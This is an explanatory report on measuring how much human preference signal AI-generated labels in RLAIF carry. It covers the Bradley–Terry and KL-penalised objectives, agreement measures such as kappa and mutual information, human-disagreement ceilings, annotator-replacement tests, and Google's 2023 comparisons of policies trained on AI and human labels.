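# Measuring how much human signal AI-generated preference labels contain

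## What counts as human signal in an AI preference label

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to train chatbots to give the kind of answer the labels favor. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model supplies some or all of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company Anthropic, introduced the term RLAIF. AI labels are appealing largely because they are cheaper. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the cost of one human label at about a dollar or more and one AI label at less than a cent.

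The labeling model (the labeler) learned to predict human writing. Most labelers then learned from example answers, many of them written by people, and a good number also learned from human preference labels in an earlier round of RLHF. So an AI label may partly repeat judgments that human raters already gave. Several different percentages could describe how much it repeats, and they can be far apart.

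### From one pair of responses to a trained policy

In an invented example, somebody asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A is three plain sentences: blot it, rinse with cold water, use wool detergent. Response B is a bulleted list of nine tips, one of which, to use hot water, would shrink the jumper.

In RLHF a human rater reads both and picks A. That choice is the preference label. Developers then use many thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which gives any single response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

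$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that raters chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score leaves every predicted probability the same.

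Next comes the policy, the model that the whole exercise is meant to improve. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find odd text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

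The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted from the starting model's. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this shift.

RLAIF keeps all of this but replaces the human rater with an AI labeler. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the labeler a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text in question, two responses numbered 1 and 2, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They then take the log-probabilities that the labeler assigns to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. A softmax converts these into a preference by raising $e$ to the power of each and rescaling the results to sum to one.

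Suppose A is shown first and the labeler gives log-probabilities of −0.30 to "1" and −1.69 to "2". Exponentiating gives 0.74 and 0.18 (the remaining 0.07 or so belongs to other continuations and is dropped), and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. Labelers tend to favor one position regardless of what is in it, so Lee and colleagues ask again with the order reversed and average the two results. If A gets 0.60 when shown second, its average is 0.70 and the pair's label is [0.70, 0.30]. This is a soft label, whereas the human rater's label was just "A".

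Reading probabilities this way is now somewhat old-fashioned. Lambert notes that developers more commonly use a judge model that writes out its reasoning and then selects an answer, which gives them a choice but no probability. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, estimate the probability by running the same comparison several times and taking the share of runs that an answer wins.

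The reward model can learn from the soft label directly. For this one pair, the training loss is lowest when $\sigma(r(A)-r(B)) = 0.70$, a score gap of about 0.85. A hard label would push the gap as wide as the rest of the data allowed. Lee and colleagues remark that training a reward model on AI labels is a kind of distillation, which means copying one model's behavior into another.

How strongly the trained policy favors A depends on the penalty as well as the reward gap of 0.85. The best policy under the objective above has the form $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B and $\tau$ is 1, the trained policy favors A by 7 to 3, which matches the labeler's odds. If the developer sets $\tau$ to 0.5 instead, the same labels produce a policy that favors A by more than 5 to 1.

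Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the human comparison probability, $P_{human}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, with an AI proxy, $P_{AI}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. The key questions, they say, are how well the proxy matches human judgment and how its bias affects later training. Both questions concern how the two probabilities relate, not how the AI probability arose. A labeler might match human raters because it learned from their earlier labels or because it learned from a large number of forum posts, and the formula would be the same in both cases.

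### How human input reaches the label

There are at least six routes from people to the soft label in the example:

1. Pretraining text. A base model, one trained only to predict text, has already absorbed reviews, advice columns and arguments about which of two answers is better. When a language model judges that a principle applies to some output, Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats the verdict as evidence about what the words mean and how people apply them, drawn from "the vast bank of pretraining data".
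2. Demonstrations. Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. A demonstration shows one acceptable answer and compares it with nothing.
3. Human preference labels in the labeler's own training. A labeler with this history is an RLHF-tuned labeler.
4. Written principles and few-shot examples in the labeler's prompt. Bai and colleagues used on the order of ten principles, which they describe as chosen in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way. Some of Lee and colleagues' prompts resemble the detailed rating instructions that human annotators receive.
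5. The prompts and responses under comparison. Bai and colleagues took many of their harmful prompts from crowdworkers whose task was to bait a model into bad behavior. Lee and colleagues had their labeler judge pairs from existing human preference datasets, so people had already settled which posts and conversations the AI labels would be about.
6. Developers' choices. Somebody picks the labeler's prompt and the checkpoint (the saved version of a model) that goes forward.

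Recycled human feedback, in the strict sense, consists of human verdicts on pairs of responses that helped train a labeler and reach a new model through its AI labels. Only the human preference labels in the labeler's training fit this definition. The other items on the list are different kinds of human input.

This boundary is not strict, because human preference labels can also affect AI labels indirectly. Models write many of the demonstrations that developers now use for instruction tuning, and if human preference labels shaped those models, the demonstrations can pass on some of that effect. An RLHF-trained model may also have written the responses being compared. Developers' choices can depend on human labels even when the labeler never trained on any. For example, Lee and colleagues used versions of Google's PaLM 2 that had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning,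 but they chose the labeling prompt for each task by checking which variant agreed best with human labels on a few thousand pairs.

For summarization they compared eleven prompts, so their choice of prompt carries at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits of information. The human dataset for the same task holds 92,000 comparisons, so a labeler trained on it could in principle take in up to 92,000 bits, though far fewer in practice, since raters are noisy and many of their choices are predictable. Prompt selection therefore lets in only a small amount of human signal, but that amount still matters because a few well-placed bits can have a large effect. Bai and colleagues make this point about their principles, which contain so little information that, in their view, each bit is worth careful study.

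*Constitutional AI* also shows how easily a summary can conflate the routes. The list of principles was the only human oversight for judgments about harm, but the abstract presents it as the only human oversight overall. Bai and colleagues started from an assistant already trained on human labels for helpfulness, and they mixed more of these labels with the AI ones when they trained the reward model.

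This report distinguishes human text from human feedback. People wrote the text for each other, and nearly all of it has nothing to do with chatbots. The feedback consists of judgments of model outputs, made by a particular group of workers following one company's instructions. A labeler that relies on text has learned a general sense of what people find helpful or offensive. A labeler that relies on recycled feedback may reproduce those workers' habits, such as favoring long answers or tidy lists. A developer using such a labeler would still be relying on human raters, even if they believed they had replaced them.

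### Four things "human share" can mean

Suppose someone states that AI labels are 80% human. They could have any of four quantities in mind.

The most common measure of human signal is labeler agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI labeler chooses the same response as a human rater. More generally, human signal is how well AI labels predict human ones. Xia and colleagues write $g$ for the probability that a human prefers the first response and $\tilde{g}$ for the labeler's probability, and they call any difference between the two bias.

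A second meaning of human signal is the number of labels that change when the labeler is trained without the human preference labels and labels the same pairs again. Measuring this takes an ablation, an experiment that removes a component and measures the effect. This meaning is the closest to the everyday idea that the labels "come from" human feedback.

Another question is what human labels add once AI labels are available. Xia and colleagues built a training method around this question, using a large set of response pairs with AI labels and a small set with both AI and human labels. On the small set, they compute the training loss once with each kind of label, and the average difference estimates the error that the AI labels introduce. They subtract that estimate from the loss on the large set. If a different model wrote the responses in the small set, they also reweight the pairs in that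 set so that it resembles the large one. If the two kinds of label agree on every pair in the small set, the correction is zero and the human labels have added nothing new. They warn that mixing a few human labels into a large pool of AI labels does not generally remove the bias. Lee and colleagues instead added AI labels to a full set of human labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. Their experiment tests what AI labels add, so it provides very little evidence about what human labels add.

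The last of the four is an additive division of credit, in which the shares for pretraining text, demonstrations and human feedback sum to the whole. Most people seem to expect a percentage to mean this. It is also the hardest of the four to define, because it requires a rule for splitting credit for whatever the sources achieve only in combination.

Ten invented pairs are enough to distinguish these quantities. Each pair has three labels, one from a human rater, one from an RLHF-tuned labeler, and one from a version of that labeler trained without the human preference labels.

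| Pairs | RLHF-tuned labeler agrees with the rater | Version without human feedback agrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | yes | yes |
| 7–8 | yes | no |
| 9–10 | no | yes |

Labeler agreement is 8 out of 10, or 80%, both with and without human feedback. But removing the feedback changes 40% of the labels, because the two versions choose differently on pairs 7 to 10. The feedback corrected the labeler on two of these pairs and made it wrong on the other two, so agreement alone doesn't show the feedback's effect.

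In this example, pairs 9 and 10 are the only ones that compare a bulleted list with a response that isn't one, and the RLHF-tuned labeler picked the list both times. With a handful of human labels on pairs of that kind, the developer would find the pattern and could reverse the AI label wherever it occurs. Agreement would then rise from 80% to 100%, so the human labels would add 20 points. If the two misses had followed no pattern, human labels on these ten pairs would not have helped with the next ten, and their added value could have been close to zero even though agreement was still 80%.

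We can divide the credit for an AI model's preference labels between two sources, pretraining text and human feedback. We assume that feedback is useless without pretraining, since a model that cannot read would label at random and agree with the rater on 5 out of 10 labels. If pretraining text alone raises agreement from 5 to 8, and adding feedback leaves it at 8, then all the credit for the increase goes to the text.

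The labels to explain could instead be the RLHF-tuned labeler's own ten. Random labeling reproduces 5 of them, text alone reproduces 6, and text with feedback reproduces all 10. Text and feedback therefore share credit for the 5 labels beyond random labeling. If feedback is added after text, it accounts for 4 of those 5, or 80%. If it is added before text, it accounts for none. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the possible orders, gives feedback 2 of the 5, or 40%. This equals the effect of removal here only by coincidence.

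So a single labeler on ten pairs has several correct figures: 80%, 40%, 20%, and then 0%, 40% or 80% again.

### Source, baseline and outcome

A percentage of human signal is meaningful once we specify the human source it refers to, the baseline without that source, and the result being explained.

The source of the human signal matters because the signal can reach a label by six routes. If all human input counts, nearly 100% of any AI label is human, since a labeler trained on no human text could not read the prompt. That is true but not useful, because it holds for every AI label.

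The baseline matters because "without human feedback" could mean a base model, a model that stopped after instruction tuning, or one that went through the same preference training with labels from another source. A base model also lacks the demonstrations used in instruction tuning and may be worse at answering multiple-choice questions, so using it as the baseline attributes some effects of instruction tuning to human feedback.

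The measured effect of human feedback depends on whether the outcome is the label or the trained policy. In the wool jumper example, suppose that removing human feedback from the labeler's training moves its soft label for response A from 0.70 to 0.55. The labeler still picks A, so a count of changed labels would show no effect. But with $\tau$ at 0.5, the trained policy would favor A by only about 1.5 to 1, down from more than 5 to 1, which means the human feedback accounted for most of its preference for A.

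Human labels are an imperfect standard for judging AI labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. A disagreement rate of 20% could therefore come from careless human raters or from a systematic bias in the AI labeler, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a deeper worry that some human judgments may be produced by the way the question was asked. The argument goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. The paper treats "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, yet they may draw different levels of support. To the extent that this happens, some of what an AI labeler fails to reproduce is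 an effect of question wording. It's unclear how much, and the proposed remedy is to test whether people give the same answer to paired wordings.

The quantity a developer should care about depends on the purpose of collecting human judgments. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. On the extension view, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to their own preferences, and they were less inclined to hire annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For this purpose, a short list of principles written by the designers may carry more of the relevant signal than any quantity of recycled labels.

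On the evidence view, annotators provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. It therefore makes sense to measure agreement, and where a label came from matters mainly for judging whether it is independent of other labels. Counting both an old human label and an AI label that repeats it counts the same evidence twice.

Coyne's remaining view gives annotators authority. A representative group of people is entitled to a say in how the system behaves, and its judgments bind the designers because of who made them. Even perfect agreement with the group therefore seems insufficient, since an AI labeler does not gain the group's authority by reaching the same verdicts. Crowdworkers who were not chosen to be representative would have no such authority to pass on through recycled labels either. Written principles might carry it if a representative outside body writes them, as in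 Collective Constitutional AI, where Coyne treats the labeler's verdicts as extending that body's judgments.

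## Agreement between AI labels and human raters

To measure labeler agreement, a developer needs only response pairs that people have already judged. Lee and colleagues first turn each soft label into a choice, so the label [0.70, 0.30] for the wool jumper pair becomes a vote for A. Labels of [0.51, 0.49] and [0.99, 0.01] would also become votes for A, with equal weight. The researchers then count how often these choices match the human ones.

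### Kappa and bits

A coin flip agrees with a human rater on half of all pairs, so 78% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the rater and the labeler chose independently, each at their usual rates. If both pick the first response about half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.28 / 0.50 = 0.56.

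Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one answer is common. Suppose the pairs always compare chatbot X with chatbot Y, and both the rater and the labeler pick X 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so an observed agreement of 78% gives a kappa of only 0.31.

Mutual information measures how much the AI label reveals about the human one. With balanced labels, we start with one bit of uncertainty about which response the rater chose. If the labeler is wrong equally often whichever response that was, then seeing its label leaves us with 78–22 odds, and the reduction in uncertainty is

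$$I = 1 + 0.78\log_2 0.78 + 0.22\log_2 0.22 \approx 0.24 \text{ bits.}$$

A labeler that agrees with the rater on 78% of pairs supplies 0.24 bits, about a quarter of the information in the rater's choice. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the labeler tends to agree or disagree with the rater. A labeler that agreed on only 22% of pairs would have a kappa of −0.56 but would supply the same 0.24 bits, because a developer could reverse its labels.

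### Google's agreement figures from 2023

Lee and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: choosing the better summary of a Reddit post, the more helpful chatbot reply, and the less harmful chatbot reply. Their labelers were three sizes of PaLM 2, which is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The kappa and information columns below are calculated from the agreement figures, assuming balanced labels and symmetric errors.

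| Task | Labeler | Agreement | Kappa | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Harmlessness | PaLM 2 L | 72.1% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness | PaLM 2 L | 69.1% | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Summarization | PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Summarization | PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Agreement is 15 points lower for the smallest labeler than for the largest, but its labels contain about four fifths less information. Lee and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' stronger position bias explains some of the drop, on top of a general loss of ability. None of the three models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the 15-point difference arose without any such training on human preference labels.

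The figures for PaLM 2 L come from the prompt that agreed best with human labels on each task. For summarization, a prompt with detailed instructions that asked the model to reason before answering beat the plainest prompt by 1.9 points. The best prompt for helpfulness gained 1.3 points over the plainest one. For harmlessness, a plain prompt with two worked examples gained 2.7. Some of each gain may be luck, because Lee and colleagues chose the best prompts using the same pairs they report results on. Either way, choosing prompts by their agreement with human labels added little to the agreement figures.

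Putting more human input into the prompt sometimes reduced agreement. On summarization, adding eight hand-picked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues checked that the prompts still fit in the context window, and they suspect the examples were a distraction because the model already understood the task well.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

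Lee and colleagues considered 78% agreement good because human raters of the same summaries agree with each other only 73–77% of the time, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. They took the human range from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that collected the labels.

OpenAI's raters used a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs rated with confidence, which were those marked 1, 2, 8 or 9. The 73–77% range includes pairs at every confidence level except those on which someone was indifferent. Two OpenAI researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a hired rater agreed with a researcher 77% of the time. Both figures are for summaries from one small model.

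Pairs that raters judge confidently should be easier. To get reliable labels for choosing between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each rater where they expected 80% agreement with researchers. Agreement rates in their study ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The right human benchmark for Lee and colleagues' pairs is therefore probably closer to 80% than to 75%.

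This difference of a few points decides whether the labeler looks better or worse than a person. Suppose that every pair has one underlying preference, that each rater matches it with probability $p$, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.854$$

Even a perfect labeler would then agree with a rater on only 85.4% of pairs. If a labeler matches the underlying preference with probability $q$ and a rater matches it with probability $p$, they agree with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. With $p = 0.854$, 78% agreement implies $q \approx 0.896$, so the labeler would be right more often than the raters used to grade it. But if raters agree with each other on 80% of these pairs, each rater is right 88.7% of the time and the labeler only 86.1%.

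#### Do raters make independent mistakes?

Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the assumption that raters' mistakes are independent. On pairs judged by several people, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Raters also agreed with each other 72% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each rater would be right about 83% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. The majority would then agree with the researchers 78% of the time, which is close to the observed 77%.

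This check can only detect mistakes that differ between raters. If all the raters and researchers share a bias, the calculation counts that bias as part of the underlying preference.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work for long periods under stress may start to reward different things, such as immediate emotional validation, and that raters who share working conditions may shift together. Averaging over many labels would remove the effect if each rater's state varied independently around a stable preference, but not if raters shifted persistently in the same direction. For now this is a hypothesis with an audit plan, and they acknowledge that most public evidence about strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from ranking chatbot responses. The evidence for other shared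 biases is better. They cite an analysis of existing preference data in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's own views.

A modest bias shared by all raters would be enough to make agreement with them an unreliable measure of how often a labeler identifies the better response. Suppose every rater is biased toward the worse response on 10% of pairs, and two raters still agree 75% of the time. A labeler that always identified the better response would agree with a rater on 78.3% of pairs. A labeler that had absorbed the bias, and chose the response raters lean toward 89.6% of the time, would agree with a rater on 78.0% of pairs but identify the better response on only 81.7%. With a few thousand pairs, we couldn't tell these two labelers apart by their agreement with raters.

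#### Is there one preference to match?

The calculation also assumes that people who disagree are making mistakes. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Seven people compared pairs of responses overall and then on particular attributes, such as specificity. They agreed on 62.1% of overall choices but on 92.3% of attribute comparisons. They mostly saw the same differences between responses but weighted them differently, which doesn't look like careless rating. The study is small, and the researchers chose 21 of its 23 cases because AI judges had disagreed on them, so the percentages shouldn't be read as typical.

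The ceiling is lower if raters disagree because they have different priorities. For example, half the raters might prefer brevity and the other half detail. If the two groups agree on half of all pairs and disagree on the rest, and nobody makes mistakes, two randomly chosen raters agree 75% of the time, as before. But no labeler can agree with a randomly chosen rater more than 75% of the time, because either label on a disputed pair matches only half the raters.

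We can work out the whole range between these cases. Let $g$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first response in a given pair. Two raters agree on this pair with probability $\tfrac12\big(1+(2g-1)^2\big)$, and the best possible labeler agrees with a rater with probability $\tfrac12\big(1+|2g-1|\big)$. Averaging over pairs, and writing $\kappa_h$ for the kappa between two raters, the highest kappa that any labeler can reach satisfies

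$$\kappa_h \;\le\; \kappa_{\max} \;\le\; \sqrt{\kappa_h}.$$

For raters who agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_h$ is 0.5 and the ceiling on a labeler's agreement with them is between 75% and 85.4%. The ceiling reaches 85.4% only if every pair is equally contentious. If disagreement is concentrated in evenly split pairs, the ceiling is close to 75%, and a labeler that agrees with raters 75% of the time has almost no room to improve.

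### Testing whether a labeler can replace a rater

Human raters agree with each other much more on some tasks than on others, so an AI labeler's agreement with humans is hard to interpret without human–human agreement on the same items. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) builds this comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three human annotators and roughly 50 to 100 items.

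The test holds out one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the labeler each match the remaining raters. Suppose two raters pick response A, a third picks B, and the labeler picks A. If we hold out the third rater, the remaining two both chose A, so the labeler beats the held-out rater on this pair. If we hold out one of the raters who chose A, the labeler and the held-out rater made the same choice, so they tie, which counts as a success for both.

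Averaging over pairs gives two rates for each rater $j$: $\rho_j^f$, how often the labeler does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^h$, how often the rater does at least as well as the labeler. The labeler wins against rater $j$ if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for AI labels being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The labeler passes if it wins against at least half the raters after a correction for running several tests at once.

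MT-Bench, one of the ten datasets, consists of expert comparisons between conversations with different chatbots. The experts agreed with each other on 66% of pairs. GPT-4o, the best of six labelers, matched the experts' majority choice on 68%, but none of the six passed the test without examples or reasoning in the prompt. A majority is less noisy than one expert and therefore easier to match, so the two figures don't show that GPT-4o outperformed the experts. The dataset also has only about 82 pairs per expert and two judgments on a typical pair, so a labeler as good as the experts might still have failed.

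The best evidence on current labelers comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the 2025 test. The 2025 test requires the same raters to judge every item, which rarely happens in preference data because many people each judge only a few items. *AltRA-Test* draws three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the AI label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The labeler passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% of the human level in at least 95% of resampled datasets.

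Omar and colleagues ran 18 models as labelers on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations when the prompt asked for reasoning, and in 95 when each model used the prompt that suited it best. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed on eight and nine of 17.

The dataset most relevant to RLAIF is MultiPref, which holds human preferences between pairs of model responses. Three humans had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and replacing one with either version of GPT-5.6 lowered it to 0.24. Two of the three pairings in a mixed panel involve the AI label, so we can estimate each AI labeler's alpha with one person, which is about 0.36 for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-5.6, compared with 0.28 between two people. If we treat the labels as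 balanced two-way choices, agreement with one person is about 68% for Gemini, 61% for GPT-5.6 and 64% for another person. Under the same assumption, the highest alpha any labeler could reach would be between 0.28 and 0.53.

By this estimate, one current labeler predicts a random rater's choice better than another rater does. That is a strong result for AI labeling, but the standard is low because two raters agree only 64% of the time. Most of the other preference datasets in the study, which cover generated images, video and speech, have human alphas below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test on those datasets, because even random labels can pass it when human agreement is very low.

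Performance also depends on which humans we compare the AI labelers with. On a dataset of safety judgments about conversations, four labelers passed the test when compared with the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed for Latinx raters.

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 response pairs and tested 21 recent judges on a held-out quarter of them. On average, the judges agreed with the reference labels 66.48% of the time. Some of those labels came from AI models or benchmark answers, so this figure doesn't purely measure agreement with people. The researchers then kept each judge's comparisons on 87 attributes fixed and used the reference labels for the other three quarters of the pairs only to learn how much weight each attribute should get. This raised average agreement on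 the held-out pairs to 71.97%. So some of the disagreement came from how the judges weighted the attributes, which could be corrected without teaching them to recognize anything new. In the three datasets where the researchers varied the number of reference labels, most of the improvement came from the first 128 to 256.

### Why agreement does not identify the source

A high score on any of these measures means that AI labels predict human ones. Very different labelers can reach the same score, so a high score doesn't establish that the labeler learned from human preference labels.

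Agreement scores can fail to distinguish a method built entirely from human feedback from one that contains none. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries written by a policy that had already gone through RLHF. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preference labels, agreed with the raters on 57.4% of pairs, while summary length alone agreed on 55.8%. With standard errors of about two points on each, we can't say that the reward model did better, even though the two methods made different choices on 38% of pairs.

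On easier pairs, which compared summaries from a model without RLHF, choosing by length matched raters' preferences only 54.4% of the time. A larger reward model matched them 70.8% of the time, slightly above the 68.6% agreement between two raters. High agreement therefore rules out the crudest shortcuts, but it can't show whether a model is recycling human feedback or has a good general understanding of what readers like, which a capable model could acquire from ordinary text.

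A labeler can have low agreement with human raters even when all of its labels come from human feedback. For example, a labeler that perfectly reproduced one of OpenAI's raters would agree with another of those raters only about 72% of the time. PaLM 2 L, which had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored higher than that, though on easier pairs.

A perfect copy of earlier feedback would agree even less with raters who have different tastes. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred response tends to be wordier in the Nectar dataset and less wordy in PPE Best-of-K. A labeler that had learned to favor length from labels like Nectar's would agree less with the PPE Best-of-K labels because it was faithfully repeating that earlier feedback.

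The replacement tests have the same limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between fixed options, a labeler that always predicts the majority vote does at least as well as every held-out rater on every item. This is true whether the labeler learned general standards of quality or memorized the answers. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that memorization is possible, since MT-Bench is public and may have been in the training data of the models they tested. Omar and colleagues note that their test cannot detect errors that the labeler shares with the human annotators. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to find recycled feedback, because a shared error, such as a fondness for tidy lists, is one of the more recognizable things a labeler could inherit from raters.

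Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, come closest to claiming that agreement reflects the models' earlier training feedback. Their AI labelers agreed strongly with human preferences in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They suggest this is because the dataset's preferences are "likely very similar" to those developers had used to fine-tune the models. That is plausible, but the agreement doesn't favor this explanation over the possibility that raters and models both reflect widespread ideas about good answers.

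The main experiment by Findeis and colleagues is more informative because it changes one of the inputs. They reversed every human label, so that the worse response in each pair became the preferred one. GPT-4o then wrote a short list of principles to explain 65 of the reversed pairs. Without the principles, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 27% of new pairs, and therefore with the original labels on 73%. With the principles in its prompt, it agreed with the reversed labels on 66%. In a larger repeat with 324 pairs for each step, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

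GPT-4o had the same training with and without the principles, so its training alone can't explain both scores. Its agreement with the reversed labels rose even though its usual preferences pointed the other way, so the direction of the change must have come from the principles, although applying them still relied on what the model had learned about language. We could not have inferred this from the 66% alone, or from the 73% agreement with the original labels, which could equally reflect recycled feedback or ordinary text.

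## Training comparisons between AI labels and human labels

An agreement score counts every disagreement equally, but a developer mostly wants to know whether the disagreements make the trained model worse. A training comparison measures this directly. The developer collects human labels and AI labels for the same prompts and response pairs, then trains one policy on each set of labels, using the same starting model and training procedure. Human evaluators then judge the two policies' outputs. If only the labels differ, any difference too large to be chance must come from the labels.

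This design is mainly relevant to one of the four meanings of "human share", which is what human labels add once AI labels are available. Measuring that requires another policy trained on both kinds of label, because replacing AI labels with human ones isn't the same as adding human ones. The labeler's own training stays the same throughout, so the comparison can't show how many AI labels would change if the labeler had never learned from human feedback.

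### Google's policies

Lee and colleagues trained policies for the three tasks on which they had measured agreement. Every policy began as PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model, while PaLM 2 L supplied the AI labels. Before preference training, the summarization model learned from Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and the chatbot model went through instruction tuning. These supervised models are the baseline in the table. Evaluators ranked summaries and helpful replies from best to worst. For harmlessness, they marked each reply on its own as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

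| Task and measure | Labels | Result | Length-corrected | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, win rate over baseline | AI | 71% | 59% | 74.2% |
| | Human | 73% | 61% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness, win rate over baseline | AI | 63% | 61% | 67.8% |
| | Human | 64% | 61% | 76.0% |
| Harmlessness, share of harmless replies | AI | 88% | 91% | 69.7% |
| | Human | 76% | 78% | 72.1% |

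In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, neither significantly different from an even split. The policy trained on AI labels was clearly better on harmlessness, where the baseline scored only 64%. This suggests that performance with human labels is not an upper limit on performance with AI labels.

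Part of the harmlessness result may come from how Lee and colleagues measured harmlessness. The human labels recorded choices between two responses, but the evaluators rated each response alone. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI labelers. A policy trained on comparisons could therefore do well or badly on ratings for reasons unrelated to who supplied the labels.

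The length correction estimates what the result would be if the policy's responses were as long as the baseline's. In summarization, the policies trained on AI and human labels produced summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, respectively, compared with 132 for the baseline. The correction lowered both win rates by 12 points, more than half of each policy's margin over 50%. Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect because it uses a simple regression to estimate how length affects preference.

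Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that a person preferred. Human labels produced the more accurate reward model on all three tasks, as expected, because the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels. The summarization reward models started from different checkpoints, a small departure from the design. This doesn't explain the accuracy gap between them, which would have been 4.5 or 6.3 points from a shared checkpoint, depending on the checkpoint used. Despite the gap in reward model accuracy, the resulting policies were about equally good.

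### Does higher agreement make labels more useful?

Lee and colleagues also trained a summarization policy on labels from PaLM 2 XS. This smaller model agreed with raters 15 percentage points less often than PaLM 2 L, and the reward model trained on its labels was also less accurate, at 66.4%. But evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. After length correction, both figures were 59%.

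Soft labels may explain some of this. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs. Averaging the two answers tends to leave such pairs with labels near 0.5. These labels count fully in an agreement score but have very little effect on the reward model. If the reward model starts with no preference between the summaries, its first adjustment is proportional to the label's distance from 0.5, so a label of 0.90 has 40 times the effect of a label of 0.51. A labeler that is often wrong can therefore do much less damage than its agreement score suggests if its wrong labels are close to 0.5.

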